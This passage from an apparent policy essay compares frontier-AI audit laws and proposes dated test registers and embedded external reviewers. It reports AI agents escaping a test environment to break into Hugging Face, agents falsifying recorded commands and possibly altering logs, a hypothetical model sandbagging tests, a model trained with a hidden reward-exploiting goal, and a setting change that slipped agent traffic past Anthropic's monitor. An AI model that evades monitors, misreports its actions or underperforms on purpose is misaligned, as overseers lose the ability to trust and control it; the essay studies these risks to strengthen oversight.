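The Code of Practice offers developers a way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test models that pose the most serious risks, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar model already assessed, or the developer searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers include the evaluators' available reports when they report to the Commission, subject to confidentiality. The evaluators cannot give developers orders, but their findings can reach the Commission, which has that power.

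Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the most advanced AI developers. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois law requires annual audits of companies that train models above a certain size and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these versions on its premises without taking notes.

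Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly describes the law as a move from trusting documents that developers write to verifying what the developers do. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it faithfully. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the law also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." AI auditors have barely begun to write such standards, which financial auditors already have.

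The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois's attorney general, the only person who can sue under the Illinois law, also gets a redacted copy. The auditor must list any material departures from the law, but the attorney general might not see all the details without asking for more. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, 100 times the Illinois maximum for later violations.

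The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, has no legal penalty. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to the same report. Each company is supposed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the results. The auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended," as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which leaves the developer to decide what the controls should do. None of the four commitments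 requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

On December 3, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. But they have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for their technical controls in place, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors could arrive a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. This might help if the companies let them influence the standards, though the auditors would then be judging rules they had helped write. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

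The government's own reviews of new models are hard for outsiders to assess too. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for these reviews. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House said it had no plans to publish the framework it would use. Even if officials announced that a model had passed, outsiders would not know what it had to do to pass.

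Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The state's emergency management agency can let a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if it finds the federal standards substantially equivalent. The companies that signed the Accord accepted that writing its measures into law may eventually make sense. If Congress enacted them without requiring publication, the agency would have to decide whether an audit that only the board reads is substantially equivalent to one that the public can partly read.

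## What developers would have to write down at the time

Even an auditor with access to all of a company's files can review only what someone wrote down. METR, for example, could criticize the wording of Anthropic's staff survey because Anthropic had kept the questions and the original answers.

A contemporaneous record consists of documents made at the time of a test, event or decision, then dated and preserved so that later changes are visible. An account written months afterward depends on memory. Whoever wrote an undated account may already have known the outcome, and a file that staff can overwrite may no longer match what they first wrote.

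A developer can fairly easily prove that a file existed by a given date. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents, and the developer can give the code to an outsider without showing the file. Changing even one comma in the file would change the code, so when the developer later hands over the file, the outsider can check that it is the original.

A dated record can still be selective. A developer could run twenty tests, write up each one the same day and keep only five of the reports, all of them genuine. To prevent this, someone has to record each test when it starts, before anyone knows the result. Accounting, toxicology and medicine tightened their record-keeping after scandals, and their experience gives some idea of how well such rules work.

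### Auditors' working papers

In the autumn of 2001, staff at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of Enron, shredded documents about the energy company as federal regulators began to investigate it. The next year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which addressed the destruction of evidence and required a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), to set rules for the papers that auditors keep.

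The resulting standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, requires the audit file to have enough detail for an experienced auditor who had no part in the work to understand what the audit team did, found and concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when, and include significant information that contradicts the team's final conclusions. A team member who disagrees with those conclusions should put the disagreement in writing.

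The team has to finish gathering evidence before its report comes out, and then has 14 days to assemble the file. After that, nobody may delete anything. Anyone who adds a document must give the date, their name and the reason. The firm keeps the file for seven years.

When the PCAOB adopted the standard in 2004, it explained that people find it hard to reconstruct their work months later, because staff leave and memories fade. An auditor's oral explanation can clarify a written record but cannot by itself prove that the work took place. The board had first proposed a tougher rule, borrowed from California law, which would have presumed that undocumented work never happened. Accountants objected that courts might apply the presumption against them in lawsuits, and the board dropped it.

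The standard still leaves some room for selection. Auditors may leave out information that at first seemed to contradict their conclusion if they later found it incorrect or incomplete. This is sensible because it keeps mistakes such as misread invoices out of the file, but the auditors themselves decide what was incorrect or incomplete. Heron's developer could say that the failed break-in was "incomplete" because engineers had not yet finished the safeguards.

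Evidence on whether the standard worked is mixed. In 2019 KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, agreed to pay $50 million for misconduct that included altering past audit work after its staff obtained stolen information about which audits the board would inspect. The standard did not prevent the alterations, but it made them a clear violation. The board has since cut the time auditors have to assemble a file from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). According to Bramwell, in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, the change gives auditors less opportunity to alter files improperly, so the board was evidently still worried about this twenty years after it adopted the standard.

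The PCAOB also inspects a sample of accountants' files, so a firm that keeps poor records risks getting caught. AI developers run most of their own safety tests, and no comparable body routinely inspects their files.

### Animal studies and clinical trials

By the mid-1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a company in Illinois, was doing more than a third of the toxicology testing in the United States. Federal scientists then found that its staff had invented data and replaced dead animals without recording the replacements. Regulators re-examined its studies and judged roughly seven in ten invalid.

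The Food and Drug Administration responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which took effect in 1979. Scientists must write a protocol for each study and explain any later change to it. Staff record data promptly, sign and date each entry, and correct mistakes without hiding the original. A quality assurance unit, independent of the people running the study, keeps a master schedule listing the start date and current status of every study at the laboratory, including abandoned ones.

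These rules make fraud like that at Industrial Bio-Test harder, but their effect is hard to estimate because nobody measured how common such fraud was before and after. They do little to improve a study's design. In 2009 Myers and colleagues argued that regulators had trusted industry studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, because the laboratories followed good practice, even though some of the studies used insensitive methods.

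Medicine went further by making part of the record public in advance. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that the drug company had concealed trials in which the antidepressant paroxetine failed to help children. That September, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish new trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 federal law required registration for many trials and the later posting of results. Each registry entry names the main outcome the researchers will measure, so others can see if they later switch to a more flattering one.

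Registration seems to have helped. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large trials of treatments to prevent or treat heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become common. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since better standard care also makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated their antidepressant study with four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials with negative or questionable results, compared with 3 of 36 for the older drugs. Published results overstated the newer drugs' benefit by about half as much, but 6 of the 15 trials were still unpublished.

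Someone also has to check the register against what is later published. Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five top journals with their registered plans and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the editor. The journals published only 23 of those letters.

AI tests are harder to register than drug trials. A drug trial takes years and involves hundreds of patients, so it is difficult to hide and has an obvious starting date. Many AI tests take only minutes and little money, so staff could run one privately before deciding whether to register it.

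### Eight records for a frontier model

These rules suggest eight records that a developer could keep for each of its most capable models.

| Record | What it contains | Problem it addresses | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test register | Every safety test started, with its date and status, including failed and abandoned tests | Reviewers don't know how many tests the reported passes came from | Staff may run tests without registering them |
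| Thresholds | The passing score, the number of attempts and the rule for repeats, all fixed beforehand | Staff can move the limit after seeing a result | The limit may have been too lenient from the start |
| Version and conditions | The exact model, safeguards, prompts, tools and time allowed | A result may come from a different model or an easier setup | The test may measure the wrong thing |
| Decision memo | Who approved the release and why, signed and dated before it | The developer can replace a weak reason with a better one later | The stated reasons may not be the real ones |
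| Dissent | Objections to the decision, with the answers | A divided decision can look unanimous | Staff may be afraid to object |
| Incident log | Failures, near misses and outside warnings, with the time someone read each one | Warnings can disappear or sit unread | Nobody may have noticed the incident |
| Index of withheld items | Each item's date, author and subject, and the reason for withholding it | Readers can't see that something is missing | The description may mislead |
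| Certificate | A named person's statement that the record is complete, and what he or she searched | Nobody is responsible for omissions | The person may be mistaken or dishonest |

The register of tests matters most. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. If a developer reports five passes from twenty tests, a reviewer needs to know about all twenty to calculate the pass rate.

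However, a "test" is hard to define. Engineers try things out on models constantly, and a company that had to register every attempt would soon stop taking the register seriously. One workable rule would let a developer cite a test as evidence of safety only if staff registered it before running it. Developers would then have a reason to register the tests they expect to pass.

A developer could still try a test privately and register it only if the model did well. The registered run would be a new one, so the developer could not simply report its luckiest score, but it could leave out tests that the model reliably fails. A reviewer could look for these omissions by comparing the register with logs from the computers that ran the tests. Suppose the logs list 200 safety tests and staff left ten off the register. A reviewer who checks 20 of the 200 at random has a 66% chance of picking at least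 one of the ten. If staff left off only one, the chance is 10%. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose a habit of leaving tests out, but they would usually miss a single omission, even a damaging one.

The rule for repeating a test deserves as much care as the passing score. Heron broke into the network in 4 of 20 attempts, and the limit was two. If its true success rate was 20% and the new safeguards did nothing, it would have a 21% chance of passing a repeat by luck. With three repeats, the chance of at least one pass would be about 50%. A developer could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand how many repeats it will allow and combining their results unless the model or its safeguards have really changed.

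The full logs of a test can run to thousands of pages, so reviewers will often read samples. Auditors have to record how they chose a sample, and the PCAOB gives the example of taking every 40th invoice, starting with number 452. An AI developer that chose transcripts by a similar rule could not pick out the most reassuring ones.

A decision memo would be less likely to become a list of every possible reason if it had to state which piece of evidence mattered most and what result would have changed the decision. The developer should finish the memo before release, so that the reasons are fixed before anyone knows how the model behaves in public. It could close the rest of the file 14 days after release, as auditors do, and add later evidence only with a date, a name and a reason.

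### Heron's release, written down

Suppose Heron's developer had kept all eight records. On May 4, staff register the simulated break-in and record the model's version, the network of 30 machines and the limit of two successes in 20 attempts. The model succeeds four times, so they mark the test as failed. On May 11, they register the week-long attack exercise. The next day they mark it as abandoned, give cost as the reason, and note how far the testers had got.

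On May 20 the developer registers a repeat of the break-in with new safeguards. The form requires a list of any other changes, so someone has to enter that the network now has 12 machines instead of 30, and explain why. There might be a good reason, such as that the other 18 were identical copies that made no difference to the attack. Or the reason might be that rebuilding the full network would have delayed the release by a week.

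The engineer who thinks the repeat was too easy would file her objection, the safety team would have to answer it, and the release committee would read both. In the original example, the committee received her memo and ignored it. Here, its members would have to sign a decision memo that mentions the failed test, the smaller network and the objection, and some of them might prefer to spend the extra week instead.

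The incident log shows 140 reports from trial customers, 23 of them unread. One of the 23 describes the suspicious answer that sat in the support inbox. The committee doesn't know this, but it can see how many reports are unread and ask someone to read them before the vote.

The developer does not want to publish the attack scripts, so it lists them in the index of withheld items and shows them to the external reviewer. The head of testing compares the register with the computers' records and signs the certificate. She adds that she did not check tests run by an outside contractor, so the reviewer knows to examine those.

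If the committee releases Heron on June 1 anyway, the reviewer can judge that decision using nearly everything the company knew. The register covers every version of the model, so it includes the results from three months earlier, and nobody has to argue about whether those older tests belong in the record.

The reviewer would still need new experiments to find out whether a network of 30 machines resembles a real hospital's network, or whether Heron had deliberately done badly on the tests.

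### What the law makes developers keep

New York came close to requiring good test records. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to keep enough information on their tests and results for outsiders to repeat the tests, according to National Law Review. An early New York State Senate version of the bill would have required developers to record this information "as and when reasonably possible" and keep it for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

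Amendments that Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, removed this requirement. She had negotiated them with legislators, and they repealed and replaced the original text, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. The new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires developers to publish a report with each new model. Large developers' reports must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. But the Act's transparency and reporting duties no longer include keeping test records that would let someone else repeat the work. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, which is a fair description of the publishing rules but overlooks the loss of the record-keeping duty.

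Even the original clause had a gap. It covered tests "used in any assessment" of the model, so Heron's developer could have argued that it never used the abandoned exercise in an assessment.

New York's financial regulator, which will administer the Act, might restore part of the duty by rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the regulator has broad power to make rules. Developers could object, however, that legislators removed the duty on purpose.

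The amended Act helps with two of the eight records. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to relax a threshold quietly. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the Act defines these narrowly, so developers would not report most near misses to the state. The definition includes deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

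California's SB 53 relies on truthful public summaries and on what companies retain internally, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. It does not require developers to register their tests. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have 15 days to report an incident under SB 53. Illinois allows 72 hours and requires developers to keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years. This preserves the auditor's conclusions, but the auditor may have had to base them on whatever test records the developer happened to keep.

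The EU Code of Practice has the most extensive documentation requirements. Companies that sign it promise to document their evaluations and safeguards, track the key decisions in their risk assessments, and keep the documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Their reports to the European Commission should include random samples of model inputs and outputs from tests, which prevents a company from choosing the best examples. But signatories do not have to keep the material in one place and can compile it when the Commission asks, as American agencies often do when someone sues.

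None of these laws requires an employee of the developer to certify that the developer's safety record is complete. A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the lead assessor at the outside organization that assesses a very large developer to certify that the assessment report "does not omit any material information." An outsider can honestly sign this without knowing what the developer left out of the files. A certificate from the developer's head of testing would be more useful, because she is in a better position to know.

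### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had worked on the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the Nimrod Review of 2009. The Nimrod had flown for more than thirty years, so the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. They rated fuel leaks as "improbable," meaning one or two aircraft might have a leak in the whole life of the fleet, but the air force's own fault data showed about 40 leaks a year.

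BAE Systems had also left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. It did not disclose the scale of this to its customer at the meeting where it presented the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without properly checking it.

This is the strongest warning against requiring a long list of documents. A developer could fill in all eight records without thinking any harder about its model. The PCAOB saw a similar danger in audit checklists and wrote that initials beside each step should generally not be the only proof that someone did the work.

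But the Nimrod also had a useful record, the fault data, in which maintenance staff noted leaks as they found them. The safety case was an argument written largely without this data. A register of tests is more like the fault data than the safety case, because staff make each entry before they know what argument it will support. However, the register would do no good if the reviewer were as careless as QinetiQ.

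In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that safety cases for AI could go the same way. They use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what a company has already decided. They argue that most proposals for AI have the developer justify the model after building it, whereas aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they passed the final tests. If they are right, the register should cover training as well as the release decision, including any change that made the model's written reasoning less reliable, as METR suspected had happened in Anthropic's case.

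Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, which he proposed calling "risk cases." Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea.

### Candor, lawyers and cost

Courts protect agencies' internal advice because they worry that staff will be less frank if it may be disclosed. The same worry applies to AI companies, where an engineer might raise a concern in conversation that she would never put in a signed memo.

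The rules for animal laboratories sensibly let government inspectors examine a laboratory's data but exempt the quality assurance unit's notes on the problems it found from routine inspection, so that its staff can write frankly. An AI developer could similarly limit access to dissents by showing them to an external reviewer without publishing them. The record could also leave out most conversation. When accountants complained that they would have to write down everything they said, the PCAOB answered that they did not need to document every discussion or early conclusion. The eight records would need to include only objections to the final decision and facts such as the number of machines in a test.

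Employees who dissent also need protection. Illinois forbids developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations of its law, and large developers must offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the ban on retaliation might not protect an engineer who thinks a lawful release is unwise, because she is not reporting a violation.

Lawyers will also shape the files. They might edit the decision memo until it contains nothing an opponent could quote, or advise staff to send awkward findings to the legal department and claim that the messages are confidential legal advice. But American courts protect communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so sending the first email about the failed break-in to a lawyer would not protect the fact that it happened. Lawyers would have less influence over a register that software fills in as each test starts than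 over a memo that several people draft.

A company may also decide that keeping no records is safest, since nobody can demand a document that doesn't exist. This is a good argument for making record-keeping compulsory, because under a voluntary system the most careful developer would create the most evidence against itself.

The register should take little time to keep. If a developer ran 500 safety tests before a release and each entry took ten minutes, the work would take one person about two weeks. The thresholds, dissents and answers take longer because they require thought, but a company about to release a powerful model should be doing that thinking anyway. A small company with a weak model gains much less from these records, so lawmakers could reasonably require them only from the large developers that the state laws already single out.

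### Logs that AI agents write

AI agents increasingly run tests, write code and summarize results, so they also write many of the records. An agent may make a mistake in describing a test, or leave out a failure if it has learned to seek good scores. With enough access, it could also change the log afterward.

Developers can make later changes to the log easy to detect by including in each entry the hash of the one before it, so that altering an entry breaks the chain from that point on. If the developer sends the latest hash to an outsider every hour, neither an agent nor an employee can rewrite older entries without creating a mismatch. The log should also be stored on a system that the agents under test cannot modify.

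This protects what the agent first wrote, but even a prompt, dated entry can still be false. Reviewers therefore need records that the agent did not produce, such as computer logs of which programs ran and which machines they contacted. They can compare some of these records with the agent's account.

Thousands of agents can also produce more text in a day than a team of reviewers could read in a year, so other AI systems will probably do most of the reading. Those systems may make the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the logs, particularly if both come from the same developer, so people would still need to read a random sample.

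Laboratory rules require a person to sign each entry partly so that someone is accountable for it. An AI agent cannot lose its job or be fined for a false entry, so if an agent writes the log, a named employee should still sign it. That employee should have checked enough of the log to answer questions about it.

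## Access to staff and systems

A developer could keep all these records honestly and still be wrong about its own safeguards, because staff can record only what they know. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents. The system monitored traffic it identified as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The employee found that changing one setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from elsewhere, so the system would probably miss it. A bug also kept the system from detecting the helper agents that an agent starts for parts of its work.

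*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses METR found as previously unknown. If Anthropic's staff did not know about them, nobody could have mentioned them in the company's files, and a reviewer who read every file would have had no reason to doubt the monitoring.

Accurate documents can also mislead readers about practice. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic. But in July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, did not run on the tests involved. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions in the traffic it covers, but covers only 60% of all traffic. It will catch 48% of harmful actions if they are spread evenly across all traffic, and fewer if they occur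 mostly in unmonitored traffic. A developer that reported only the 80% figure would be accurate, but readers could overestimate how many harmful actions the monitor catches overall.

### What an embedded assessment involves

An embedded assessment gives outsiders access comparable to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues say reviewers should see the same information as the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Reviewers usually work in the company's offices and on its computers, so the company does not have to send sensitive material over the internet.

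The table shows the seven choices that a developer and a reviewer have to make.

| Question | Options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can reviewers examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, the models' own goals and behavior | At least these three |
| Where does the information come from? | Systems, staff, documents | All three |
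| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, until reviewers have answered their questions, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If it cannot be continuous, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Both sides agree on all four beforehand |
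| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government if they fail to act |

Reviewers can check each of the three sources of information against the others. If Heron's developer wrote that its test machines had no internet connection, a reviewer could try to reach the internet from one of them. The reviewer could also ask engineers how often they had made exceptions, and might hear about a workaround that nobody had thought worth recording.

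A developer that picks the date of a review can invite reviewers when it expects good results, and any announced visit gives staff time to tidy the files. Inspectors of food and drug factories make unannounced visits, but these are harder to arrange when reviewers need security vetting and company computers. Keeping reviewers at the company continuously avoids much of this problem and lets them update their findings as the company changes its systems. But staff may still be more careful in front of a reviewer, or move awkward conversations to a channel the reviewer cannot read.

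### Refusing a request

Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer supply any further information a reviewer requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse. It should share that reason with the reviewer. Unlike a challenger in court, the reviewer would not first need evidence of a gap in the record. A reviewer who asked for the results of Heron's abandoned attack exercise would get either the results or the reason for the refusal.

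The reviewer still has to know what to ask for. An embedded reviewer is more likely to know this than an outsider, and might notice, for example, that the testers had reserved computers for a week but used them for two days.

The rule also leaves open who decides whether a reason is good enough. A developer could answer "commercially sensitive" to every difficult request, and no judge could overrule it. A reviewer could partly make up for this by publishing a list of refused requests with the developer's reasons, so readers could see whether the refusals mostly concerned one subject.

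### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have workspace and equipment at the company and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

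Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that companies could redact material that was legally privileged, confidential to someone else, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavorable. Anthropic would decide how to treat a finding that was both unfavorable and commercially sensitive, so its power to interpret these categories could matter a great deal. In its heavily redacted November assessment, METR described a broader right to redact any non-public information, though METR could say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's own findings depended on the missing material.

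Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It has said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

After Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's commitment as ongoing. Before either promise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not run the model involved or look directly at data from the company's infrastructure, and OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information. An OpenAI employee investigating the same incident would presumably have faced fewer restrictions. METR has since also published a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

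### Inspectors with legal powers

Anthropic has compared its arrangement to resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose head refused the bank charter in *Camp v. Pitts*, keeps examiners continuously at the banks it supervises that have more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

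These inspectors have much the same working arrangements as METR. The nuclear commission's rules require a plant to give inspectors access equivalent to a regular employee's, and forbid staff from warning one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

The main difference between these inspectors and METR is legal authority. A bank examiner can question the bank's officers under oath, and the bank cannot make the examiner leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down. METR works at Anthropic under an agreement with the company and cannot compel an answer or delay a release.

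Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Based on the published terms, Gyges is right about authority.

However, an inspector with legal power may not use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. METR has the opposite problem. It can find weaknesses but has to rely on Anthropic to fix them. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings from March, but METR's public account describes no formal procedure that would have applied if the company had refused.

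Governments could supply the missing authority. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Legislators would have reason to read it critically, because Anthropic would be helping to design its own inspection.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Little direct evidence exists on how much a review benefits from access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it.

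Developers often train AI models with a reward model, a second program that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The researchers trained their model on documents they had written about invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this goal.

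Three teams received the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer could, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal activity and trying to provoke revealing answers.

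This result suggests that access helps, but it comes from only four teams. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skilled members, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. All three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot show which helped more.

The task was also easier than a real review in some ways. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data included the documents about the invented flaws, so a good search could lead almost straight to the answer. A real model might acquire an unwanted goal without any document describing it. The experiment did not test what reviewers gain by interviewing staff or watching a company at work, so it supports giving them data and weights more than it supports placing them inside the company.

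A reviewer who could examine versions of a model saved during training might also see changes that a reviewer with only the final version would probably miss. Charnock and colleagues cite research on the training of OpenAI's o3, in which the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model may later learn to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning, or to phrase them innocently.

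### Publishing evidence or a verdict

An embedded reviewer may read thousands of pages and publish thirty. The public then has to trust the reviewer's selection as well as the developer's. To address this, Cotra proposes that reviewers publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible.

She thinks the field is immature and that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify. She therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for evidence, rather than like auditors, who check a company's statements. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could decide for themselves what the evidence meant.

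Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard for competitors to arrange privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do, could help set standards. Readers could tell a demanding evaluator from one that was too friendly with its host.

The last benefit is most relevant to the problem of a second selector, but it depends on how much the developer lets the reviewer publish. Cotra accepts that limited time and redactions make complete openness impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had an appendix on methods but omitted the instructions METR gave to the AI systems that helped with the analysis.

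Reviewers can also publish evidence selectively, even without meaning to. If METR ran twenty tests at a company and described only the five most interesting, readers would have the same difficulty as when a developer reports only five passed tests. Reviewers should therefore keep a register of their own tests too, and publish as much of it as they can.

Publication would not let most outsiders repeat the work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. She also said that reviewers' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

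### Dependence, security and time

Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. The companies that METR assesses have also given it access to their models, and tokens to use them, for its research and engineering. Money may be less of a worry, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

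METR has published findings that companies would not have welcomed, but any reviewer who wants to keep working inside a company has some reason to be lenient with it. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts of interest, rotating reviewers, and making them wait before they take a job with the developer or its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised. Banning everyone with ties to the industry would go too far, because it would exclude many of the people who understand the systems.

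Developers also worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

These incidents partly support embedding, because material that stays on the developer's computers is safe from weaknesses in the reviewer's network. Reviewers will still remember what they saw after they leave. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only researchers directly involved may know about unreleased models, and they refer to the models by codename. This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the embedded team's judgment.

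Embedding reviewers at a developer takes time from both. The investigation at OpenAI grew from two planned days on site to six. It covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. A large developer can afford that, but qualified reviewers are scarce. Placing six reviewers at each of the six companies in the White House Accord would take 36 people away from other work, such as testing models before release.

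A company that lets reviewers in also takes the risk that a court may order it to disclose their findings. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. As with record-keeping, a legal requirement to let reviewers in would stop developers from gaining an advantage by keeping them out to avoid this risk, but it would do little good until there were enough reviewers to do the work.

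### Does access replace a record?

The investigation at OpenAI suggests that even a reviewer who was at the company every day would need dated files. METR and Redwood Research arrived after the break-in and had to reconstruct it largely from transcripts. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing because some test environments had reset or stopped early. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and results differ from what the agents did.

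Being on site helped the investigators understand the evidence they had, but it did not let them recover activity that nobody had saved. They asked how OpenAI had put the data together and requested a more complete set of transcripts when the first one proved limited.

Interviews have the same weakness as the affidavits in *Overton Park*, which is that they are given after the decision. If a reviewer asked in December why the committee had released Heron on June 1, the members' answers would be weaker evidence than the decision memo they signed before the release. The reviewer could use the interviews to ask about anything unclear in the memo.

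A reviewer who attended the committee's meeting could also take dated notes during it, creating a record that the developer did not write. This works only if the developer cannot edit the notes. Charnock and colleagues mention having lawyers review the notes, or placing them in escrow, where a third party holds them. Escrow seems better because it can protect the developer's confidential information while preserving what the reviewer first wrote.

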